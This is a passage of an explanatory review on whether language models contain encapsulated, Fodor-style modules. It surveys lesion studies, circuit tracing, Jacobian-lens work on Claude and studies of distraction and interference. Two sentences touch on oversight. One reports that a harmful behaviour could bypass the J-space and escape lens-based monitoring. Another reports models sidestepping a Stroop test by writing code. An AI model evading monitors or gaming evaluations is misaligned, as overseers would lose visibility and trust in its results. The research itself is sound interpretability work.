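Separable subspaces matter for encapsulation because they would allow a head's read subspace to include grammar and exclude meaning. This study does not show that any head is that selective, and most of the grammar heads that McGee and Blank tested were not.

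### How specialised groups form

Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, used attribution patching to follow the earliest training steps of the model Pythia-410M. Two of their 14 tasks required a singular or plural noun after words such as "that" and "those", one with regular nouns and the other with irregular ones. These tasks shared 15.3% of their top neurons before training, when all the weights were random.

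This overlap can't reflect anything the model had learned. It probably arises because the two versions of a prompt in both tasks end in different words, such as "that" and "those", so the same neurons respond to the difference whatever their weights are. In a third task, an adjective followed these words, so both versions ended in the same word, and the overlap with the other two tasks was below 3%. Li and Li leave the cause open because their attempts to isolate it gave conflicting results. Overlap alone is therefore weak evidence of a learned module, and lesions and comparisons with less capable models are stronger evidence.

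Training then increased the overlap in two sudden jumps, around steps 18 and 80, and it was between 53% and 61% afterwards. A second training run had a similar pattern. Overlap among the physical tasks rose only briefly, and the model had not yet begun to learn the physical or social tasks. Membership of the shared group kept changing. Only 165 neurons belonged to it at both step 24 and step 80, while 1,124 joined and left at least three times. Early in training, the groups have little in common with the fixed neural architecture on Fodor's list, though they may be more stable in a fully trained model.

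### Middle layers that combine information

Han and colleagues' reasoning neurons were mostly in the middle and late layers, and other work suggests that models combine information most in their middle layers. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded the strength of each attention head's output while models wrote 100-token answers. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information was redundant (available from either head alone) and how much was synergistic (available only from both together). Depth perception is synergistic because it depends on comparing what the two eyes see.

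In models from several families, the middle layers were the most synergistic, while the early and late layers were more redundant. Pythia-1B lacked this pattern at the start of training and developed it gradually. Adding random noise to a quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems most when those heads were the most synergistic and least when they were the most redundant.

This looks a little like Fodor's division between encapsulated systems at the edges of the mind and open systems at its centre. But synergy is a statistical relation between the strengths of two heads' outputs, and doesn't show what information either head can access. Two heads could be synergistic without exchanging information, and a redundant head could use the whole context. The result is also compatible with separate groups of neurons in the same layers, since each group could receive information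 that the heads had already combined.

### Networks trained to keep parts separate

Lesions in ordinary transformers often have little effect because other components compensate. *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) reports that McGrath and colleagues named this self-repair the Hydra effect in 2023 and found that later MLP layers do some of the compensating. Kerce tried to reduce the effect by training every layer, not just the last, to predict the next token.

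He compared two six-layer models that differed only in whether they were trained with supervision at every layer. On a test of only eight prompts, silencing two heads reduced correct use of capital letters by 11.4% in the model with this supervision and by 2.1% in the other. The largest ratio in the paper, 23 to 1, compares average effects of 1.15% and 0.05% on a pronoun test, and neither is distinguishable from zero. However, effects on individual pronoun questions varied about ten times as much in the model with supervision at every layer, which suggests that it compensated less.

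Another approach is to penalise a network for using many connections. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) did this in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, using small networks, including a tiny transformer, that learned five arithmetic rules. When they silenced all but the weights that mattered most for one rule, the network could still apply that rule but did worse on the other four. In their main experiments, the later layers became specialised while the first layer remained largely shared.

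*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) studied image classifiers, not transformers. The researchers divided a layer into groups of neurons and let only the most active group respond to each image. Groups came to specialise in categories such as dogs or vehicles, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. When all the groups stayed active during training, they also specialised, but they came to depend on each other and did not work well alone. So a specialised component can still need information from its neighbours.

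### Why a lesion doesn't show encapsulation

A lesion shows what depends on a component, but not what the component can draw on, which is what encapsulation concerns. Similarly, if a company closed its legal department and its contracts suffered while its payroll carried on as usual, this would show that the contracts depended on the department, but not which of the company's files the lawyers could read.

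Specialisation doesn't establish whether a component is informationally encapsulated, since the specialised face recogniser could use everything a person knows. A component could also be encapsulated without being specialised. For example, damage to an early head that always attends to the previous word might harm almost every task, even if the head uses very little information to select a position.

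One part of Han and colleagues' experiment does bear on the flow of information. When they altered the physical-reasoning neurons during social tasks, the answers changed little, so the models made little use of those neurons there. But this result is open to Caplan's objection, because physical facts hardly mattered in the social tasks. For example, whether someone feels proud after being praised doesn't depend on how charcoal reflects light.

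#### A circuit that looked closed

The best-known circuit in a language model illustrates how a lesion can make a process look more closed than it is. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a book to". The circuit has 26 attention heads, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), and works roughly as follows:

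1. At the second "John", some heads detect that this name has already appeared.
2. At the final "to", other heads read this information and change the queries of a third set of heads so that they avoid "John".
3. The third set, the name movers, attends to "Mary" and copies it into the output.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) also describes heads that work against the name movers and make "Mary" less likely.

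On this account, the circuit finds the repeated name, rules it out and outputs the other one. It should therefore fail if both names are repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this by inserting "Mary was happy" before the second "John". In a longer version, they also added that Mary sat on a bench. They measured how strongly the model preferred "Mary" to "John" as the difference between the two names' log probabilities:

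| Prompt | Whole model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| One added sentence | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Two added sentences | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The added sentences considerably weakened the whole model's preference but had much less effect on the circuit alone. Nainani and colleagues found that the lesion caused this difference, so it is not evidence of encapsulation. To test a circuit alone, researchers replace the activity on every path outside it with an average over many prompts. This removed the paths that would have carried the information that "Mary" was repeated too, so the circuit could detect only the repetition of "John".

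One of the heads from step 2 divided its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the whole model, but attended mostly to "John" in the isolated circuit. When the team traced new circuits for the longer prompts, they found all the same heads, with additional connections that brought them information from the added words.

This is not a clear breach of encapsulation either, because a repeated name is the kind of input the circuit normally handles. But it does show that a circuit's apparent limits can result from where researchers drew its boundary.

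#### Tracing what a head used

Other studies found that the circuit changes with the prompt. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports subtle differences in the circuit when the first two names swap places. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Whenever a head attended to a word, they broke down the residual stream into the contributions of earlier components along particular directions. They then removed the most important contributions one by one until the head's attention fell below a threshold.

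Which contributions mattered depended on the order of the names in GPT-2, but more on small changes of wording in Pythia-160M. Models given the same task in four languages reused many of the same heads, but those heads often responded to different signals in each language. A lesion study that tested only whether a head was necessary could miss this difference.

This kind of tracing comes closer to testing encapsulation because it works backwards from a component to the information it used. Most of the contributions lay along a single direction, which suggests that heads read quite narrowly. But the same heads used different signals when the prompt changed, so a trace from one prompt doesn't show everything a head could use.

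#### When other components compensate

Self-repair makes lesions harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that when researchers disable the main name mover heads, backup heads take over some of the copying. A lesion may therefore have no effect even if the model normally uses the component. This compensation could make two abilities look independent when one actually depends on the other.

Self-repair is also evidence about what affects the backup components. Within a forward pass, a lesion can change a later component's activity only by changing its input. If lesioning the main heads changes a backup head's activity, the main heads must therefore affect that head's input, directly or through other components. This effect may carry very little information, however, because a lesion can affect later heads through normalisation alone.

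### What a lesion study would have to add

A lesion study can provide evidence about encapsulation only if it uses a task in which information from one domain helps with another. Han and colleagues give the example of a detective novel, in which predicting the next word may require both working out a motive and judging whether a bullet could have come through a window. They leave the question of how information passes between the systems to future work.

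A simpler test could start with two short stories. In one, Wei's glass lamp falls onto a stone floor, and in the other it falls onto a thick cushion. If the model, asked how Wei feels, answers "upset" for the first and "relieved" for the second, it can use the physical facts to answer a social question.

Researchers would then record the neurons that they had already identified with ordinary social tasks. For comparison, they would measure how much those neurons change when the difference is plainly social, such as whether a friend praises or insults Wei. Next, they would run the story with the stone floor but give the physical-reasoning neurons their values from the story with the cushion:

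- If the social neurons also shift towards their values from the cushion story, they are open to what the physical-reasoning neurons carry.
- If the answer changes but the social neurons do not, the model has combined the two kinds of information somewhere else, perhaps at a later stage that overrides them.
- If neither changes, the physical information may have taken another route, and the test is inconclusive.

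Even after the first result, a defender of encapsulation could argue that "the lamp broke" is part of the social system's normal input. A second experiment could therefore keep the accident the same but add an earlier remark that Wei hated the lamp and had hoped for an excuse to replace it. If the social neurons responded to the accident as before while the model's answer changed to "pleased", that would be much better evidence of encapsulation than a selective lesion.

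Researchers would also have to prevent self-repair from confounding the result. They could hold likely backup components at their values from the undamaged run, while letting the path from the altered neurons to the social neurons change. Repeating the test with different components held fixed would show whether the result depended on which ones they chose.

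## Interventions on what a model can report and reason with

Researchers can test whether a process uses a piece of information by changing that information while leaving the model's components intact. Suppose someone could directly alter a viewer's belief about the lengths of the Müller-Lyer lines. If the lines still looked just as unequal, the process that produces the visual impression would not be using that belief. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They altered the information a model uses to answer questions about a text, then checked which of its other abilities also changed.

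The study borrows its framework from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain consciousness. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly unconsciously. A little information at a time enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read, and people can report this information and reason with it. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describe vision, language and motor control as encapsulated circuits connected by the workspace (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). This is close to Fodor's division between modules and central systems, so if a language model has a workspace, the processing outside it might be encapsulated. The study concerns only how information is used, and takes no position on whether models have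 experiences.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues first needed to find the representations that a model could put into words. They did this by calculating how a small change in the residual stream affects what the model says later:

1. Run a prompt through the model and pick a layer and a position.
2. Calculate how a tiny change to each entry of the vector there would change each entry of the final vector, both at that position and at later ones. A table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
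3. Average the tables over many positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one table *J* for each layer.
4. Multiply any vector from that layer by *J*, and compare the result with every token in the vocabulary, as the model does with its final vector.

In symbols, for layer ℓ:

*J*ℓ = the average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) ÷ ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*) over prompts and positions, with *t′* ≥ *t*

lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*J*ℓ*h*))

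Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the vector at layer ℓ and position *t*, and *U* is the table the model uses to score tokens. "Norm" is the model's usual normalisation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The result is a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model output, immediately or later. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens's output includes "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt also reflects how the concept is used in that particular prompt.

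The lens gives each token its own direction in the stream, called a J-lens vector. A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so a combination of enough J-lens vectors could produce any state of the stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the states that a few of these vectors, usually 25 at most, can produce without negative weights. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the stream's variance, and it had meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers.

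#### Swapping two concepts

To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each J-lens vector the stream contains and exchange the two amounts. If it contains 5 units of "Spanish" and 1 of "French", then:

new vector = old vector − 4 × (the "Spanish" vector) + 4 × (the "French" vector)

The swap leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. When the team swapped "spider" for "ant" in the question about legs, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In tests on 50 similar questions, Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that fit the swapped-in concept in 70% of trials.

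To test whether any direction that represents spiders would have worked as well, the team found directions for such unspoken concepts by a method that did not use the lens, and split each direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when the team also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. Most of the remainder's effect therefore depended on later layers writing the new concept into the J-space.

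### Spanish passages and French answers

Gurnee and colleagues then looked for abilities that do not depend on the J-space. They used eight short passages that never named the language they were in. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage changed language partway through. At the tokens of the question, the team swapped the J-lens vector for the passage's language with that of another language. The results for a Spanish passage were as follows:

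| Task | Normal answer | Answer after swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

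Across the eight passages, the answers to the first two kinds of task followed the swap on essentially every trial, but the continuations and the detection of foreign sentences hardly changed. The name of the language appeared in the lens output about equally often in all four kinds of task, so it was present even when the model did not use it.

The experiment largely avoids Caplan's objection that a system may ignore information only because it is irrelevant, since the language of a passage is highly relevant to continuing it.

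But the team changed only the vectors at the question's tokens. The vectors at the passage's tokens still represented the original language, and attention could draw on them. The model may have continued in Spanish because it took the language from the passage and not from the altered positions. If so, the result shows where this process gets its information, but not whether it can read the J-space.

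### Character counts and line breaks

The second experiment used text with lines of roughly equal width. To continue such a text, a model has to track the length of the current line. The team used eleven passages and again varied the task. In one example, the model stated a count of 46 characters. When the team swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, the stated count became 65. When asked for only the first letter of the count, the model changed its answer from "F" to "S". But when it only had to continue the text, it broke the line in the same place as before.

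Here the team made the swap at every position, so the model could not have recovered the original J-space count from earlier in the text. But while the model was only continuing the text, the lens detected essentially no numbers, and exchanging two amounts close to zero leaves a vector almost unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that the model can place a line break without a count in the J-space, but not that the line-break process would ignore such a count if there were one.

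The results also bear on Fodor's idea of limited central access. The count normally stays out of the J-space but appears there when a question requires it. Similarly, when the model predicted an adjective as the next word of a passage, the lens did not find "adjective" or "adj". When the model was asked which part of speech would come next, adjective-related words appeared in its J-space as it processed the same passage. Access to this information therefore depends on the task, whereas Fodor thought that much of a module's internal work stays out of reach even when a person wants to report it.

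Dehaene and Naccache mention a similar separation in people. A visual illusion can change what people see and report without necessarily affecting their hand movements. Similarly, a model can state the wrong count while still breaking lines correctly.

### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the effect of removing most of the J-space's contents. At each position, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors from the stream. They kept any vector whose word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the intervention would not simply prevent the model from giving its answer. They repeated this over three ranges of layers and tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks.

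Five tasks were almost unaffected even by the heaviest removal:

- answering multiple-choice knowledge questions
- finding the odd one out
- extracting an answer from a passage
- classifying sentiment
- judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable

On seven other tasks, the model's performance fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These were decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, combining two facts, translating and writing sonnets. The remaining two tasks used the same mathematical word problems, one with written working and one without. The model did much better when it could write out the steps, presumably because the text then held intermediate results that it would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

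Anthropic says in a summary for general readers that the J-space is not involved in speaking fluently, recalling simple facts or using correct grammar. The claim about facts seems too broad. After the J-space was removed, the model still did well on multiple-choice questions, but not on trivia questions, for which it had to produce the answer itself.

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that don't need the J-space "automatic", and acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks these will be. A task can be automatic in this sense without being mandatory. For example, continuing a passage in Spanish is automatic, but a user could probably stop it by asking for French.

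This kind of lesion provides more direct evidence about encapsulation than the lesions in the previous section, because it removes information and leaves the components in place. If the model still judges grammar correctly, the process responsible did not depend on the information the researchers removed. But Caplan's objection applies to some of the tasks. The J-space may have contained nothing that would help judge a sentence's grammar.

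Dehaene and Naccache suggested a further test, based on experiments with people and animals. In the version that Anthropic tried, the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, whenever "violin" comes first, "river" comes last. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the model's completions when many other words separated the two words, but not when they were adjacent. The model may therefore need the J-space to keep track of an association between distant words, but not to keep track of the same association between adjacent ones.

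### What an instruction can change

The swaps altered the model's internal state directly, but Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary instruction could change the J-space. They asked models to copy an unrelated sentence, such as "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the lens output included "orange" at several layers, although the model copied the sentence correctly.

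When a model was told to ignore a concept, the concept appeared in the J-space less often than when the model was told to concentrate on it. It still appeared more often than with no instruction, when it almost never did. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the "white bear" effect, in which people told not to think of something think of it more than they otherwise would.

A comparison in the study's appendix suggests a simpler explanation. Mentioning the concept without any instruction put it in the J-space nearly as often as telling the model to concentrate on it did. On tasks that involved a category or a calculation, telling the model that the concept was irrelevant reduced its presence well below this level. Telling the model not to think about it made little difference. So an instruction to ignore a concept does have an effect, but it has to name the concept, which activates it.

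The model may also need an active representation of a concept to avoid it. In another experiment, 63 prompts each implied a concept without naming it. One described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The team removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept from the earlier layers in the J-space's range. The model could still name France when asked which country the sentence described. But when asked for a country the sentence did not describe, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often as before.

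#### Representations outside the J-space

Another test in the appendix comes closer to Fodor's question because it keeps the input fixed and changes only what the model is told about it. The team showed the model a JavaScript function after the instruction "Imagine that the following code is written in Python." They also asked it to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, that a noun was a verb, and that a lowercase word was in capitals. They used 24 examples of each kind.

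They measured how strongly the J-space represented the name of the imagined property, such as "Python", at the tokens of the code or text. At the same tokens, they also took a reading from a probe, a direction in the stream that distinguishes real Python from other code. They removed the probe's J-space part so that it measured only the rest of the stream.

The instruction typically raised the first measurement by several standard deviations. It changed the second by at most about one standard deviation in any category, while real examples of the property changed it by three to six. The causal mask can't explain this, because the instruction came before the code. The model represented the idea of Python, but outside the J-space it still represented the code much as it would have without the instruction.

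Although this result closely resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion, the model had only been asked to imagine something, so there was no reason for its processing of the code to change. A person who imagines that a red wall is blue will usually still see red, whether or not vision is encapsulated. The probe also measured only one direction for each property, so the instruction may have changed other parts of the representation.

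Ambiguous input would make a better test. The word "run", for example, can be a noun or a verb. If an earlier sentence settled which it was, a process that could use this information would benefit from doing so.

### How reliable the lens is

This study's evidence for closed processes consists mostly of interventions that had no effect. An intervention can also have no effect because the lens failed to find the representation the model uses. This is less likely in the language experiment, because the same kind of swap reliably changed the model's answers to other questions about the passages, so it must have captured most of what those answers depended on.

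Other swaps worked less well. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in a range of questions, 76 of 192 trials gave the intended answer. Swaps between countries nearly always succeeded, but none of the 48 swaps between number words did. They suggest that the model may work with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in the J-space along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for those words.

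The lens also has vectors only for concepts with single-token names, so it can detect "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". In the first third of the layers, its output is mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing the model could report or contain something the lens cannot read.

Later papers describe other biases. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that, in open-weight models, the lens is biased towards features that change slowly and strongly affect the output. A running character count changes with every token, so the lens might miss it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the lens's signal is concentrated in short-range effects and a few positions. The paper treats the remaining position pairs as noise and proposes leaving them out of the average.

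These limits matter when using the lens to monitor a model. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space and the lens does not reveal it.

#### A partial replication

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of language models, tried to replicate the results with two colleagues. Their model was Qwen 3.6 27B, whose weights are public. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the results were uneven:

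- Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported.
- Instructions to hold something in mind worked moderately well.
- Tests with several languages succeeded.
- Tests with rhyming poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks may be due to mistakes in the experiment or to a weaker model.

On questions that required two facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as "France" and "Paris" have closely related representations. If they do, swapping "France" might change the answer to a question about Paris even if the model never combined two facts. In the Claude models, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this explanation for those models.

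Nanda does not list the language and line-break swaps among the tests, so this replication does not cover the two experiments most relevant to encapsulation.

### Whether the automatic processes are encapsulated

If the J-space plays roughly the role of a person's beliefs and goals, then the language experiment looks like evidence of cognitive impenetrability, a weaker property than encapsulation. The model's reportable representation of the text's language did not influence the process that determined the language of the continuation.

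The automatic processes clearly use the context. The passage determines the language of the continuation, and the preceding characters determine where a line should end. One could reasonably count these characters as the line-break process's own input. Continuing a passage is a much worse candidate for encapsulation, because the next word may depend on a person's name, the tone of the opening paragraph or almost anything else in the text.

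The J-space also has some influence on how the model continues a text. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space's contents while the model read ordinary documents, most of its predictions stayed the same. Those that changed included some that depended on a conclusion about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The experiments therefore support impenetrability at most for particular steps, such as choosing the language, rather than for text continuation as a whole.

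A component can be closed to one copy of some information without being closed to the information itself. In the language experiment, the model represented the passage's language both inside and outside the J-space, and the swap changed only the version inside. Similarly, a program that reads one copy of a file is unaffected by changes to another copy, but it still has the information that both originally contained. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, the process that produces the visual impression does not seem to use the measured lengths in any form.

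A closer test would give the model relevant information that it could obtain only by reasoning. For example, a text with lines of about 45 characters could begin with a note that the maximum line length is now the number of minutes in an hour. Researchers would first check that the model could state the new limit and that removing "sixty" from the J-space prevented this. If the model still broke lines at 45 characters, the line-break process would not be using a conclusion the model had reached. If it switched to 60, they could remove "sixty" again to see whether the line breaks depended on it.

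Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown that processing outside the J-space consists of "clearly encapsulated modules that serve specific functions". Dehaene and Naccache write that a distinction between encapsulated modules and a global workspace emerges in training. The experiments support the more cautious statement. They identify tasks that do not need the J-space, but they do not show which components perform those tasks or what information those components can and cannot use.

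In their reply, the philosopher Patrick Butlin and his colleagues Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning, but they are not yet convinced that these form a unified system. They suggest that a language model may consist of many circuits that vary widely in sophistication and in how closely they are connected, with no clear division into modules.

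The models' weights give some support to this view. Within the J-space's range of layers, MLP layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. The input weights of 60% to 65% of neurons there matched a J-lens vector more closely than the output of any neuron in a neighbouring layer. So a large share of the components in these layers seem able to respond to the J-space. Butlin and colleagues point out that this broad influence may partly result from the method, since the lens selects directions with large effects.

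Nanda's reply suggests how some processes could still be closed to the J-space. A standard direction for a concept is useful when many circuits write and read it. But if only one circuit produces a piece of information and only one other uses it, the two can share a direction that nothing else reads. The character count may be passed this way when the model is only breaking lines. To find out, researchers would have to identify the heads and neurons that place the line breaks and check whether their read subspaces include the J-lens vectors for numbers.

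## Processing that instructions do not switch off

The J-space experiments showed that an instruction to ignore a concept can make that concept more active. This is a little like Fodor's mandatory operation, in which a process runs whatever the person wants. In a transformer, mandatory operation has to mean more than running, because every head and neuron computes its output at every position regardless of instructions, except in experts that a router leaves out. But a head can have almost no effect, for example by giving most of its attention to a position whose value adds almost nothing to the residual stream. So the useful test is whether something in the prompt still affects the model's output after an instruction to disregard it.

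### Words that become likelier once they have appeared

A language model becomes more likely to produce a word next if that word has already appeared in the prompt, even if it has nothing to do with the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They asked five models factual questions, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, and put a short context before each question. The context was a true statement about something similar (bananas are white inside), an unrelated fact (the capital of Canada is Ottawa), a false statement (bananas are green inside) or a single random word, such as "Promotion". In every condition, the word from the context became more likely. These words usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the context could raise it by a factor of 10 to 100.

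Induction heads don't fully explain this, because they copy a word when the word before it recurs, and entrainment requires no such repetition. To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues trained an on/off switch for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for a small set whose removal would favour the right answer over the distracting word. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 heads. On test questions that they had not used in the search, the distracting word fared as follows:

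| Model and prompt | Distracting word's score | Its average rank among all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model, no context | 8.75 | 1,757 |
| Whole model, with context | 12.99 | 37.5 |
| 36 heads off, no context | 7.87 | 1,707 |
| 36 heads off, with context | 8.01 | 1,290 |

The model converts these scores into probabilities. Switching off the heads removed nearly all of the increase and did little damage to other abilities, such as arithmetic and translation. The right answer ranked first in all four conditions, so entrainment changed the probabilities here without changing the model's top answer.

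These prompts contained no instruction to ignore the context. They show that entrainment needs no special reason to start, but not that it would persist despite such an instruction. Entrainment may also be sensible, because a word that has appeared in a document is more likely than most to appear again, and a person guessing the document's next word would take this into account.

The effect of model size depends on the context. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, compared seven models from one family, with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. A false statement raised its word's score by 9.69 in the smallest model and by 2.30 in the largest. A random word's score rose by 0.82 in the smallest and by 1.97 in the largest. Both trends roughly followed a power law:

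increase in score = *a* × *N*ᵇ

Here *N* is the number of parameters, and *b* was −0.33 for false statements and +0.22 for random words. A second family of models showed the same split.

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) studied whole sentences in 26 models, most of them newer. Including a sentence in the prompt made it a more likely response, even when it was false, but the effect was weaker in larger models. Larger models therefore seem better at discounting context when its meaning gives them a reason to. A random word gives them no such reason, and its effect on the response is the best candidate here for a process that runs regardless of instructions.

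Meaning does affect entrainment, however. In Niu and colleagues' experiments, false statements had a stronger effect than true ones. The heads responsible also varied with the type of question, numbering from 30 for the languages of countries to 110 for the makers of products. But Liu and Chu found a shared core of 2% to 4% of a model's heads that mattered for at least half of the 16 question types they tested.

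### Values that a model should forget

People who change their phone number may recall the old one instead of the new one. Psychologists call this proactive interference. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested language models for it by giving them lists of updates to 46 categories, in mixed order. For example, "visual art: Pollock" might come early in the list and "visual art: Basquiat" later. The model had to give the latest entry in each category.

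Each category had between 3 and 400 entries. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of entries, and many models ended up near zero. With few entries, the wrong answers were mostly recent but outdated entries from the right category. As the number grew, the models more often gave words that had never appeared in the list.

Late in the list, Wang and Sun inserted a sentence telling the model to forget all previous updates to a category. With 100 entries per category, this raised accuracy only slightly, by less than 10 percentage points. The errors also clustered around the entries just before the instruction, so the instruction did more to change which outdated entry the model gave than to prevent outdated answers.

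Inserting a fake exchange at the same kind of point in the list worked much better. Wang and Sun added a question about the current entries, an invented answer from the model, and a new request followed by the remaining updates. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate with 150 entries per category as it normally was with 30 to 45. A plain statement that a new session was starting had little effect. So the models could largely set the old entries aside, but asking them to do so worked poorly.

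Another experiment counts against the idea that outdated entries intrude whenever they are present. Wang and Sun kept the list the same length and varied how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories, but less than 5% of its answers were right when it had to report all 46. The two categories had the same number of outdated entries in both cases, so the interference depended on what else the model had to do. This suggests a limited capacity more than a process that always runs in the same way.

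Larger models resisted interference better. In three of four comparisons, models trained to reason step by step were no more accurate than the ordinary versions. Wang and Sun finished these tests in May 2025, and newer models may well do better.

### Naming the colour and ignoring the word

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. They are slower than when the word and the ink match, because a literate adult can hardly avoid reading the word. Reading is therefore a standard example of a mandatory process.

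Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave the task to models that can process images, using lists of up to 40 words. *AI fails classic attention test*, a news release from the journal PNAS Nexus, reports that GPT-4o named the ink color of mismatched words correctly 91% of the time in lists of five, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports lower accuracy at 40 words, 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the models failed, they read out the words instead of naming the ink color.

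Reading does seem to start regardless of the instruction here, but the models could usually override it on short lists. Patel argues that transformers have no mechanism for enforcing a goal against a stronger habit. Dolan also reports that some models wrote and ran code to identify the colours, and then tended to solve the task perfectly. Patel regards this as avoiding the test, much as a person might blur their vision to keep from reading the word.

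Other experiments suggest that models have at least some control over the conflict. People do better on a mismatched word if the previous one was also mismatched, as if the first conflict had made them more careful. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, found the same pattern in 12 of 13 models, and the exception was probably already too accurate to improve. When Hu removed a group of features that responded to conflict from layers 24 and 25 of one model, errors increased significantly on mismatched words but hardly changed on matching ones. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that a more specific question also reduced the interference in one model, but did not eliminate it.

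The largest comparison with people replaces the ink colour with a text label. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 54 open-weight models to name the label and ignore the word. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when the two matched to 55.5% when they conflicted, whereas people's accuracy in the original colour task fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. On conflicting trials, the models answered with the word 38% of the time. But in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict reduced accuracy by only about 4 points more than it did in people, and this difference was not distinguishable from zero. On short, simple trials, larger models may therefore show little of the effect.

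In the related flanker task, the distraction comes from neighbouring letters. A model might have to answer "A" if the middle letter is X or C and "L" if it is B or V. The correct answer for "BBCBB" is then "A", but the outer letters favour "L". De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tested six models in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*. The models were almost perfect when all the letters favoured the same answer but only 40% to 60% accurate when they conflicted. People typically score 93% to 96%. In a later version, *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026), two models trained to reason did better on this task but not at sorting cards by a rule that changed without warning, which requires a person to abandon a rule that used to work.

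### Irrelevant facts in arithmetic problems

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that adding an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems dramatically reduced language models' accuracy, even with the best prompting methods of the time. Instructing the models to ignore irrelevant information helped.

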